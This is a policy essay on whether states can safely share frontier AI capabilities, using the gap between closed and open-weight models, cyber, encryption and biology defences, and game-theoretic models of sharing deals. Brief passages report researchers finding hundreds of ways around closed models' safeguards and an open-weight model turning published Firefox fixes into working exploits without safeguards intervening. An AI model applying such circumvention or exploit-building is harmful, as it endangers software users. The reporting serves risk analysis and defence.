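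AI Frontiers and Wasil disagree less than they appear to. AI Frontiers objects mainly to the idea that governments can lock a capability away, and Wasil doesn't want an agreement to delay advanced AI permanently. He discusses a proposal for a single international laboratory that would study superintelligence while all other such projects were banned. The laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years, depending on politics and technical progress. Inspectors could help enforce the ban by monitoring large collections of chips, much as the IAEA monitors uranium. But they would have to find a forbidden training run before it finished, because inspections couldn't contain the model once somebody had published its weights.

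## Is an AI capability safe to share once it is widely available?

Once a model's weights are public, a government can offer other states the same capability without doing any harm only if everyone who would misuse the capability can already get it, official help wouldn't make them better at using it, and the offer wouldn't bring in new users who might misuse it.

### What official sharing adds to a free download

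An AI model can be free to download but still too expensive for many people to use for attacks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. Each of the six successful attacks took about $1,000 of computing, but the whole project cost more than $100,000, most of which went on preparation and trial runs. A well-funded criminal group could afford this, but a lone amateur probably couldn't.

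Technical help could therefore matter more than the weights, because experienced engineers could spare a recipient much of that preparation. Computing power also matters because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, it determines how many copies of a model a developer can run. At $1,000 each, a $1 million grant of computing time would pay for about a thousand attacks.

Official sharing also gives a model legitimacy. Ministries and companies that would never run an unsupported download may adopt a system their government endorses. Most of these new users would be harmless, but some might misuse the model. A supplier that provided a tool for finding software flaws would also have a harder time objecting if the recipient used it for spying.

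Official sharing can still be safer than a download if the supplier keeps the model on its own servers. Safeguards on a hosted model are imperfect. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the protections of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer can fix such failures. A state with good hosted access also has less reason to run an unsupervised copy.

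Even an offer that adds no harm doesn't make the capability itself safe. That depends on what defenders did before it spread.

### The lead as time to prepare

Pilz and colleagues describe the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users as a critical period. In that time, the largest developers, which will usually discover the capability first, can warn governments and use their stronger models to protect people from the weaker ones that follow. For example, developers could use a leading model to find software flaws before attackers have a model that can exploit them.

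In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an adaptation buffer. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. She thinks this can't work indefinitely, because the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling. She compares the problem to a world where a nuclear bomb took less uranium to build each year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

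Toner would use the limited time to make society more resilient. Her examples for cyber security, many of which don't need AI, include training the operators of power grids and other essential services, building new defensive tools and planning for recovery after a major attack.

The argument works only if people have the defences in place before the capability spreads. One can write the condition as

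D + R ≤ L + W

where D is the time needed to develop a defence and R is the time needed to get it to everyone who needs it. L is the lag, and W is any warning that defenders get before the capability first appears. Toner proposes to lengthen the buffer in two ways, which correspond to the terms on the right. Limited restrictions, such as keeping the newest models private, increase L. Better forecasts and tests of what models will soon be able to do increase W.

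For Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, L was 143 days, or 185 counting from when Anthropic's staff first had access.

Sometimes there is no buffer. Pilz and colleagues warn that a developer may not notice a dangerous capability until after it has released the model. A dangerous model may also need little computing from the start. They point to AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts protein structures, which took about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did. Small developers could build a harmful biological tool with that little computing without waiting for anyone else. Toner adds that new techniques could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

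Even a defender with a better model or more computing power may fail against a capability that heavily favours the attacker, which Pilz and colleagues call offence-dominant. In other cases, a defence exists but is invasive. For instance, protecting people from AI manipulation might require monitoring their private messages.

### Software flaws

The defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used the lead to look for flaws, but finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's developer has written a fix and users have installed it. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, published on 30 October 2026, tested what can happen between finding a flaw and installing the fix.

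Mozilla, which develops Firefox, publishes the code for a security fix before it sends the update to users. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to be able to read files on their computer. Epoch AI allowed up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards intervened, although the researchers had described the work as a security exercise.

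The model had learned where to look from the fixes. This makes R critical, because attackers can use a published fix to build an attack before users receive the update. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly. If a fix has to wait a full week and an attack takes 12 to 48 hours to build, users are exposed for five days or more.

The six successes are not fully independent. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate flaw that was not yet public. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder. Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Chrome, without success. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since a better open-weight model or better instructions might succeed. They make no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

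Still, the comparison suggests that the same capability can be dangerous to one product and, for now, harmless to another. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to release, and then release them faster. A company could make such changes within a lag of several months. Changing how hospitals, utilities and other organisations maintain old equipment could take much longer, and Toner acknowledges that it may be too hard to do in time.

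The wave of vulnerability disclosures in October put pressure on the same process. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 had been downloadable for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. Critical vulnerabilities were then disclosed in widely used software, including the coding platform GitLab, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a major security incident.

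When Lambert revisited his argument on 30 October, he largely stood by it but was nervous about it, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expects software companies to be forced into an expensive change in how they work. He still thinks that open models speed up existing trends more than they create a new kind of danger. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, a criminal would also have to get people to visit the malicious page. He gives little weight to the Binance incident because thieves have always targeted cryptocurrency companies.

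The disclosures are weak evidence for either side. They cover flaws that people have reported, many of which attackers may never have used. But if attackers can quickly turn a published fix into an attack, each disclosure creates urgent work for everyone who uses the software. Better evidence would be how long users take to install fixes and how often attackers exploit the flaws before then.

In principle, defenders can protect a program from a model with a fixed level of hacking ability, such as GLM-5.3, by fixing every flaw that the model can find. Each new version of the program can contain new flaws, so they have to keep checking, but they can do this before release with a model at least as strong as the best free one. The leaders' continuing advantage therefore helps defenders, provided that ordinary software developers can use the leaders' models too.

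### Encryption

A recent discovery about encryption is an example of a preparation period near its start. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers had been testing unreleased models, and they informed the US government before the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies won't publish their methods. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was valid but saw no immediate threat.

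Cryptographers have already designed encryption methods to withstand future quantum computers. These newer methods, called post-quantum cryptography, rely on different mathematics from older encryption. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for a faster switch to them, and eight technology companies backed the call (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after their statement. Most organisations have less money and expertise and will probably take longer. Nobody knows how soon an open-weight model will be able to find the same weaknesses, but seven months is near the upper end of the lags measured for other capabilities. The announcement may also shorten the lag, because competitors now know there is something to find, just as they learned from OpenAI's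 announcement of o1 that its training method worked.

Defenders started the switch early because of the quantum threat. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one of the new methods already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare. The article is about a separate discovery, a theoretical attack on the new methods that Anthropic published on 30 November. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even on a quantum computer, so it is no reason to delay the switch.

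Switching to better encryption protects only messages sent afterwards. In an advisory quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. If someone copied a message in 2026, later improvements in encryption can't protect that copy. The ability to decrypt it remains harmful until its contents no longer matter.

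### Biology

Biological defences are slower to deploy because many of them are physical. A software company can send the same fix to millions of computers, but a vaccine needs clinical trials, factories and a dose for each person. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, but longer than almost every lag measured in 2026. Most people waited even longer for a dose.

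Toner's proposals for biology include vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many diseases, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better systems for detecting outbreaks. Governments can start on all of these before they know which pathogen an attacker might use. Starting early increases W in the condition above, but it doesn't speed up factories or clinical trials much.

The buffer may already have ended for the ability to help novices create known pathogens. In 2025 Toner thought it had begun, citing OpenAI's assessment that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. That warning is now well over a year old. If open-weight models trail in biology by about as much as they do elsewhere, models with that ability are already free to download. But the lag varies so much from one skill to another that it could be different in biology.

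An attacker who downloads a model still needs a laboratory and the practical skill to work in one. Pilz and colleagues therefore suggest controlling what else an attacker would need. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and governments could restrict some laboratory equipment. These controls resemble the restrictions on centrifuge parts, and they could keep working after the model has spread. They would have to cover most suppliers, because an attacker needs only one company that doesn't check.

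Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to prevent capabilities that help attackers much more than defenders from spreading at all. But that would require stopping every developer who can build a model with such capabilities from publishing it, which becomes harder as training costs fall.

### Which capabilities become safe with time?

A capability becomes safer over time only if people use that time to remove whatever the capability could damage. The table compares several uses of AI on that basis.

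| Use of AI | What would make it safe | Could this happen within a lag of months? |
|---|---|---|
| Translating public health leaflets | Little or nothing | Already safe enough |
| Attacking software that updates automatically | Fixes that reach users before attackers can exploit the flaw | Yes, if companies release fixes quickly and keep checking new code |
| Attacking equipment that owners rarely update | Replacing it or disconnecting it from the internet | Often not |
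| Breaking the encryption of future messages | Switching to stronger encryption | For some organisations |
| Decrypting messages that someone has already copied | Nothing, until the contents stop mattering | No |
| Helping someone make a dangerous pathogen | Vaccines, early detection and controls on materials | Probably not, although controls on materials could come sooner |

Wide availability can also strengthen the case for sharing a capability that remains dangerous. Once attackers can download a model like GLM-5.3, withholding a similar one from a country's hospitals and utilities leaves them worse protected. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that systems that stop one attack can stop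 millions more, though a critic quoted in the article considers this overstated.

Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, according to Axios. That gave some defenders a short head start, and a government could use a closed model to give a foreign partner the same advantage.

The case for sharing is much weaker when the capability is help with making pathogens. A health ministry can build stockpiles and detection systems without a model that explains how to produce a dangerous virus. Giving more people such a model, along with computing power and technical support, would add to the risk even if the weights were already freely available.

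## Why does an offer of AI capability lose value as an inducement?

A leader that has decided it can safely share a capability still has to ask what other states would give up for it. A state considering the offer will compare it with what it could have without signing, so the inducement is worth only the difference:

value of the inducement = benefit of the offer − benefit of the best alternative

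A state that declines an offer of AI capability can still download open-weight models, which keep improving. If a leader handed over the best model in the world and nothing afterwards, the recipient might lose its advantage over non-members within a few months but still owe the restraint it had promised, perhaps for years. An inducement that loses value in this way is a wasting inducement.

### A worked example

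As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose a leader's best model is 8 points ahead of the best open-weight model on a capability index, the average gap that Epoch AI measured in early 2026. A state promises five years of restraint in return for the model's weights. Open models then improve steadily and close the 8 points in four months, the average lag in the same study.

The state's advantage over a free download starts at 8 points and shrinks to zero. Its total advantage is the area of a triangle, measured in point-months (a lead of one point for one month):

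8 × 4 ÷ 2 = 16 point-months

Now suppose the leader provides rolling access, supplying each new model as it appears, and stays 8 points ahead for the full 60 months:

8 × 60 = 480 point-months

Rolling access is worth 30 times as much as a single transfer. With the single transfer, the state gets nothing in return for the last 56 months of restraint. The deal as a whole is worthwhile only if the state loses less than the equivalent of 0.27 points a month through restraint.

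Open models would probably need more than four months to close an 8-point gap, because Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up before its score fully matches. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 142.2 in May 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a rise of 9.4 points in just under 11 months. At that pace, open models would take about nine months to gain 8 points, and the single transfer would be worth about 37 point-months. Even if they took two years, the transfer would be worth only 96 point-months, a fifth as much as rolling access.

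The figure for rolling access also optimistically assumes that the leader keeps delivering for five years. B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports that the American order that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June was meant to keep foreigners from using them. If a state expected a 20% chance at the end of each year that access would stop for good, rolling access would be worth about 323 point-months instead of 480.

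### What an index point is worth

Index points don't measure how much better off people are. A software company might gain a lot from an 8-point lead, while a tax office that uses AI to sort letters might not notice it.

The value of a lead can also change as AI improves. If extra capability brings diminishing benefits, so that an 8-point lead is worth half as much each year as the year before, rolling access would be worth 186 point-months at first-year rates. If the same lead instead became worth 50% more each year, the total would be 1,266. The single transfer would be worth 16 in both cases, because all of its advantage comes in the first four months. Rolling access is the better offer either way, but how much better depends on how the value of a lead changes over time, which the index doesn't measure.

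Even a brief lead in AI capability can have lasting benefits. In June 2026, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. According to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, this would help members build stronger cyber defences. A country that used a four-month lead to repair its power grid's software would keep those repairs after open models caught up. A country that only wanted to translate leaflets would gain nothing from the same offer, because free models can already do that.

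### Reactors keep their value longer

A nuclear power reactor typically runs for 40 years or more, and it can produce as much electricity in its thirtieth year as in its first. Cheaper gas or solar power can reduce its advantage, but not within months.

A reactor's owner also continues to depend on the supplier, because most reactors need new fuel every one or two years, as well as spare parts and specialist maintenance. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply India's Tarapur power station with fuel for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and a 1978 American law then restricted fuel exports to countries that didn't open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. Fuel gave the United States leverage over India only until the early 1980s, when France took over the supply.

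A state that has a model's weights can run the model without the developer's help for as long as it has computers and electricity. Hosted access is more like reactor fuel, since the developer can stop providing it. But unlike a utility without fuel, which has to shut down its reactor, a government that loses a hosted model can often switch to a free one that is a few months behind.

### The obsolescing bargain

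Foreign investors can lose bargaining power in a similar way. Eden (2000) traces this idea, known as the obsolescing bargain, to the economist Raymond Vernon's book *Sovereignty at Bay*, which applied it to natural resources. A mining company can choose among several countries, so a government that wants a mine has to offer generous terms. But the company can't move the mine once it is built, so the government can then raise taxes or seize the mine, especially if local firms have learned how to run it.

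Chile nationalised the mines of two American copper companies in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country and received nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no allies in Chile and received no compensation. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) uses the case to show that a company can protect itself by ensuring that a government would be worse off if it broke a deal.

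An AI leader that hands over a model's weights is in much the same position as the mining company, because it loses its leverage once it delivers them. But unlike Chile, which had to seize the mines to control them, the recipient state already has the weights. As free models catch up, that state has less reason to keep its promise.

The recipient can lose leverage too. If it closes its own AI laboratory and its researchers move abroad, it can't quickly start again. The leader could then supply less than it had promised.

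Vernon's prediction held up less well in manufacturing, where companies could keep bringing in new technology. Mexico's government had the most power over foreign carmakers when they wanted to enter the market. The carmakers gained power once they had ties with local suppliers and customers, and Mexico also wanted the further technology they had promised. This supports offering rolling access to AI rather than a single transfer, but new AI capability, unlike a carmaker's newest technology, may be free to download a few months later.

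According to *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain*, investment treaties now also protect companies from governments that want to renegotiate. Governments that exchange AI access for restraint would have to create similar protections themselves.

### Promises made while power is shifting

Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that a commitment problem can keep two states from reaching an agreement that would benefit both. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, because nobody can force it to keep its word. A declining rival may therefore attack early, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

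Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year, and a war would destroy 20% of it permanently. The rising state has a 40% chance of winning a war today and will have a 70% chance from next year on. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60% of the remaining 0.8, or 0.48 a year. If it waits, the rising state can demand what it would expect from a war, 70% of 0.8, or 0.56 a year. That leaves the declining state with 0.44, so it fights now if it cares enough about later years. If the rising state's chance of winning grew only to 60%, waiting would leave the declining state with 0.52, so it would not fight.

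The general rule, from Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. If d is the share that war destroys and Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning, patient states fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If d is 20%, this means a rise of more than 25 percentage points. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, so it isn't limited to wars between states.

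If the parties to a benefit-sharing bargain can't agree, the usual result is an expensive separate AI programme rather than a war. The leader may fear that the recipient will take the model and resume its own research once doing so becomes cheap. The recipient may fear that if it stops its research, the leader will get far enough ahead to ignore its promises. Either fear could prevent an agreement that would benefit both sides. Continuing supply might help, because each side would lose something by quitting.

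*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops such a system. Under Powell's condition, a state might fight to prevent a rival from gaining lasting dominance, but it would have much less reason to fight over a lead of a few months in publicly available models.

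Sharing AI can itself change the balance of power. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that bargain over territory, where each gain makes a state stronger in the next round. They avoid war as long as small gains change their odds of winning one only slightly, because one side can make a series of small concessions. War becomes possible if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds suddenly. In AI, the ability to build cyberattacks without human help might be such a concession. An AI leader might safely share many small improvements but hesitate to share that ability.

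Fearon also describes compensation, a practice in European diplomacy in which states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. This reduced the rivals' reason to attack. Sharing AI could serve the same purpose, but only while it gives the recipient a capability it would otherwise lack.

### The rising cost of restraint

The promised restraint can also become more burdensome. If training costs fall 2.7-fold to 3.6-fold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $165,000 to $700,000 in five years. A ban on training models of that capability would affect very few organisations at first, but after five years it could affect small companies and university departments, and the government would have to police all of them.

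How much the state gives up depends on what it has promised. If its citizens may still download equivalent models, they lose little capability under a training ban, though the country loses the chance to develop its own expertise. If the agreement also forbids them to use free models above the fixed level, the state falls further behind non-members with every new release.

An agreement could limit training compute instead of the model's capability. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's updated R1 came out three months later and scored about the same on the index with an estimated 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighth as many. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would have allowed R1 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As algorithms improve, such a limit becomes easier for the recipient to accept, but it also restrains the recipient less, so the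 leader gets less in return for what it supplies.

### Free models from China

On 17 June 2026, as the G7 summit ended, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a planned global organisation for AI cooperation. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts China's offer of cheap or free models with the G7's discussion of access for trusted partners.

China followed this in July with an agreement, signed by 29 countries, to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping also promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool for weather warnings. At a September summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, he proposed an open-source AI community, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China’s AI push to the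 Global South*.

A country doesn't have to join any of these bodies to download a Chinese model. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, compare the new organisation with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created to finance development. Loans take years to arrange, but China's models are already available. Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. *Two Loops* (2026), a report for the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, counts more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face.

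Countries can adopt China's models without promising not to build dangerous AI. China may still gain influence from the models. Cheung and Wang cite a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt them to also accept Chinese technical standards and rules. A government might mind accepting those standards and rules less than a ban on some of its own research.

Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* estimates that Chinese models provide about 90% of the capabilities of American ones at a fraction of the cost. If so, an American offer adds only the remaining 10%, and any conditions attached to the offer reduce its value further. That 10% could still matter a great deal to a state that wants help with difficult mathematics or cyber defence, where open models are further behind.

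China may stop giving away its best models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that openness has brought Chinese companies goodwill and attention. But Cheung and Wang see growing support for a tiered system in which basic models stay free, frontier models face a security review, and the most sensitive ones stay in China. The Ministry of Commerce has already discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

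A Chinese crackdown would make American offers more valuable. In the worked example, if open models took a year rather than four months to close the 8-point lead, the single transfer would be worth 48 point-months instead of 16. That is still only a tenth of the value of rolling access.

### What could keep an offer valuable

A recipient may come to depend on a supplier, as Mexico did on its carmakers. A health service that has built its records system and staff training around one hosted model would lose far more by leaving than an 8-point lead. This is a serious objection to measuring an offer only by how far it exceeds a free download. But governments can anticipate this dependence. Cheung and Wang explain that Beijing values open weights partly because its ministries, banks and armed forces can run them offline, where no foreign provider can cut them off. Other governments could reason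 the same way, especially after Anthropic's withdrawal in June. Dependence may therefore make a state less willing to join an agreement, even if it also makes the state less likely to leave.

Many countries also need practical help more than they need the newest model. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems, and that poor infrastructure and gaps in education and technical skills hold many back. Trained engineers and reliable electricity keep their value when a better open model comes out, so an offer to help provide them could remain an inducement for much longer than an offer of model weights.

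However, AI leaders are not the only ones who can provide such help. Any wealthy country can pay for power stations or university places, and China has offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. Shared among more than 100 countries, that is fewer than ten places a year for each, so another supplier could easily offer more.

Access could also become more valuable if the frontier speeds up. If a doubled pace widened the gap to 16 points while the lag stayed at four months, the single transfer would be worth 32 point-months and rolling access 960. Both offers would double in value, but the single transfer would still lose its advantage in four months.

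The gap may be even larger for models that companies haven't released. Access to one could be a very strong inducement, particularly for a state that fears falling permanently behind. But many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that the companies can safely release their strongest models, so the companies may be especially reluctant to share the capability that would most persuade other states.

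## Can a bargain based on continuous technology sharing enforce itself?

Rolling access is valuable only while the leader keeps supplying it, and no court can force a powerful state to do so. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use game theory to examine whether such a bargain could hold because each side would lose by breaking it. The paper is a preliminary draft, still dated July 2022 in the Centre for the Governance of AI's publication list, *International institutions and agreements*.

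### The race

Two states each have a stock of AI discoveries, and the leader starts G ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and produces a discovery with probability ν. Each discovery that advances the frontier has probability θ of being transformative AI (TAI), which ends the race. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries reaching TAI will take.

In each period, a state that does research also has a probability φ of causing a failure that inflicts a loss of λ on both states. The failure could be an accident, misuse of the technology or a destabilising effect on world politics. Knowledge the leader shares carries no such risk because the leader has already tested it.

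If only one state has a discovery, it earns α from it in every later period. If both states have it, each earns α/2. The state that reaches TAI first gains τ in every later period, and the other loses κ. Both states value a payoff next period at a fraction δ of the same payoff today.

Under these rules, when the leader shares a discovery, it loses exactly what the laggard gains, α/2 per period. A deal can still benefit both sides because the laggard stops its own research, which saves money, prevents some failures, and ensures that the leader reaches TAI first.

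In the deal that Stafford and Trager study, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays constant. In return, the laggard does no research. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends permanently and both sides go back to acting independently, which usually means racing. Game theorists call this punishment a grim trigger.

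### Why the size of the gap matters

If α is low, research isn't worth its cost to a state with little chance of winning, so a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even if the leader shares nothing. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. The effect can also occur at a somewhat higher α if failures do enough harm. Without a deal, the laggard would then keep researching, so the leader shares with even a very distant laggard to stop its risky experiments.

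When α is higher still, a laggard does research no matter how far behind it is. The leader shares only if the laggard is close enough to threaten its lead, and the laggard accepts only if it is far enough behind to prefer the deal to trying to win. A deal may therefore need a moderate gap, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. If α is too high, no gap makes a deal possible.

Their high-stakes example uses δ = 0.95, ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4. Each state that does research causes an expected loss from failures (λφ) of 0.25 a period to both sides. At this δ, a gain of 1 in every future period is worth 19 today. The deal is therefore worth this much to the laggard in each period that it lasts:

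−0.25 + 0.4 × (0.9 × 0.45 × 19 − 0.1 × 4 × 19) ≈ −0.21

The first term is the expected cost of the leader's failures. The terms in brackets are the value of a shared discovery and the loss if the leader reaches TAI. The deal has a 96% chance of continuing into the next period, so its total value is −0.21 ÷ (1 − 0.96 × 0.95), or about −2.4. The laggard expects a small loss from the deal, but it may expect a larger one from racing.

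Solving the model for the other choices gives the values in this table, which reproduce Stafford and Trager's result. The leader's values are for the moment just after it makes a discovery.

| Gap | Laggard accepts the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 40.8 | Laggard defects |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 43.9 | 43.1 | Deal holds |
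| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 43.9 | 44.4 | Leader defects |

At a gap of 2, the leader gains less than 2% by keeping its promise, so a small change in its expectations could end the deal.

Higher stakes can make cooperation easier. If losing the race means a loss of 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts the deal at any gap, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to share. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead proposes lowering the stakes in a similar race by making the winner share the prize. In Stafford and Trager's example, that could remove the leader's reason to share technology. A promise to share the prize would also need an outside enforcer, because a winner with overwhelming power would have little reason to keep it.

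Real people may not calculate as the model assumes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that the best predictor of a player's unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. This is consistent with a deal in which each side punishes the other's breaches. But falling behind made risky development more attractive because it offered a chance to recover. A party that is far behind might therefore not give up as readily as the model predicts. These findings come from exploratory analyses of an experimental game, so they are weak evidence of how governments would behave.

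### Why payments can fail where sharing works

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. The laggard would then learn nothing new while the leader kept making discoveries, so the gap would grow. As the laggard became less of a threat, the leader would be willing to pay less and less, and might eventually stop paying.

The laggard can foresee this, so it would do better to resume racing shortly before the payments end, while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying even earlier. Repeating this reasoning brings the breakdown forward to the first period, so the two sides never make the deal. A single large payment at the start also fails, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

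Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the laggard never falls further behind. Its threat to resume racing doesn't weaken over time, so the leader still has a reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager find that sharing works and payments fail mainly when discoveries come quickly but TAI is far off. If discoveries are slow, payments can last long enough to be worth accepting, and for some parameter values only payments work.

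In a footnote, Stafford and Trager mention that the leader could also let the laggard use the technology through an API, a connection to the leader's servers, without sharing how it works. They don't model this separately, but it resembles a payment because the laggard gets the benefits of current AI without learning to build it.

Revocable access therefore protects the two sides unequally. The leader can punish a breach by cutting the laggard off, but the laggard's threat to resume research gets weaker every year.

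Hosted access can transfer some knowledge. A recipient might use the model to speed up its own research, or distil the model despite the supplier's rules. Downloadable weights would give the recipient more, but it wouldn't learn from them how to train the next model. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) criticises Stafford and Trager for treating knowledge as an amount that one side can simply pass to the other. It argues that knowledge also includes a framework for drawing conclusions from evidence.

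To keep the recipient's threat credible, the leader would have to share training methods as well as models, and the recipient would need to keep a capable research team. Stafford and Trager suggest that an agreement could let the recipient do research in related areas as long as it didn't get too close to the forbidden technology. But leaders may be especially reluctant to share training methods, because those methods would help the recipient if it decided to race.

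### Cheating that the other side can't see

In the basic model, each state observes all of the other's actions. Stafford and Trager also examine two cases in which one side can cheat secretly.

In the first, the laggard can do hidden research while still accepting the leader's discoveries. It can't openly use what it finds, and a failure would expose it. But if its research goes badly, it is no further behind than when the deal began. The leader won't agree to a deal if it expects the laggard to gain from such cheating. For some parameter values the laggard doesn't gain, for example when TAI is far off or when failures are very likely or very damaging.

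In the second case, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so it can't expect one in return each time. Instead, the leader promises to share one discovery every K periods. Suppose K is 3 and the chance of a discovery is 0.4 a period, as in the high-stakes example. The leader makes 1.2 discoveries on average between deliveries, so the gap slowly grows. But there is a 22% chance that it makes none, and after enough periods without a discovery it would have nothing left to share. The laggard couldn't tell this from cheating, and the deal would end.

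Stafford and Trager find that a scheduled deal can still work if discoveries are moderately likely and moderately valuable, and if each has only a small chance of leading to TAI. But in each case they study, only one side's actions are hidden, so they don't show that a deal could survive if neither side could see what the other was doing.

They are less worried about a leader that hides discoveries, because it usually can't profit from them without releasing products. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) similarly assumes that an AI company's internal capabilities become visible, and start to produce profit and risk, only after a delay. That assumption is weaker now that companies can widen their lead by using unreleased models in their own research.

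### If a third party publishes the knowledge

Stafford and Trager assume that the laggard can get knowledge only from its own research or from the leader. The analysis below adds a third party to their high-stakes example, a publisher that gives knowledge away but doesn't compete for TAI. It assumes that what the publisher releases is as safe as what the leader shares.

A single publication can break a deal or make one possible. If it narrows the gap from 2 to 1, the laggard prefers to race. If it narrows the gap from 3 to 2, both sides will accept a deal that the leader would have refused at 3.

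Suppose the publisher keeps releasing knowledge so that neither state is ever more than two discoveries behind the other. When the gap reaches two, the publisher unconditionally gives the laggard exactly what the leader was offering in return for restraint. The leader's offer is then worth nothing, which makes it the extreme case of a wasting inducement.

The threat of punishment also no longer deters the laggard. If it races, the leader can stop sharing, but the publisher still keeps the laggard within two discoveries of the frontier. Racing is now worth 6.9 to the laggard, up from −4.7, while restraint is still worth −2.4. The leader can't save the deal by sharing newer discoveries, because even at a gap of 1, racing is worth 6.3 and restraint is worth −2.4.

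A publisher makes the punishment for a breach harsher for the leader. Without one, the leader can withhold discoveries and hope to leave the laggard far behind, but a publisher keeps the laggard close whatever the leader does. The leader therefore has more reason to keep its promise, while the laggard has less.

Which effect matters more depends on how far the free knowledge trails the frontier. The table shows the gaps at which a deal holds.

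| Most discoveries behind that free knowledge leaves a state | Gaps at which a deal holds |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | None |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2, 3 and 4 |
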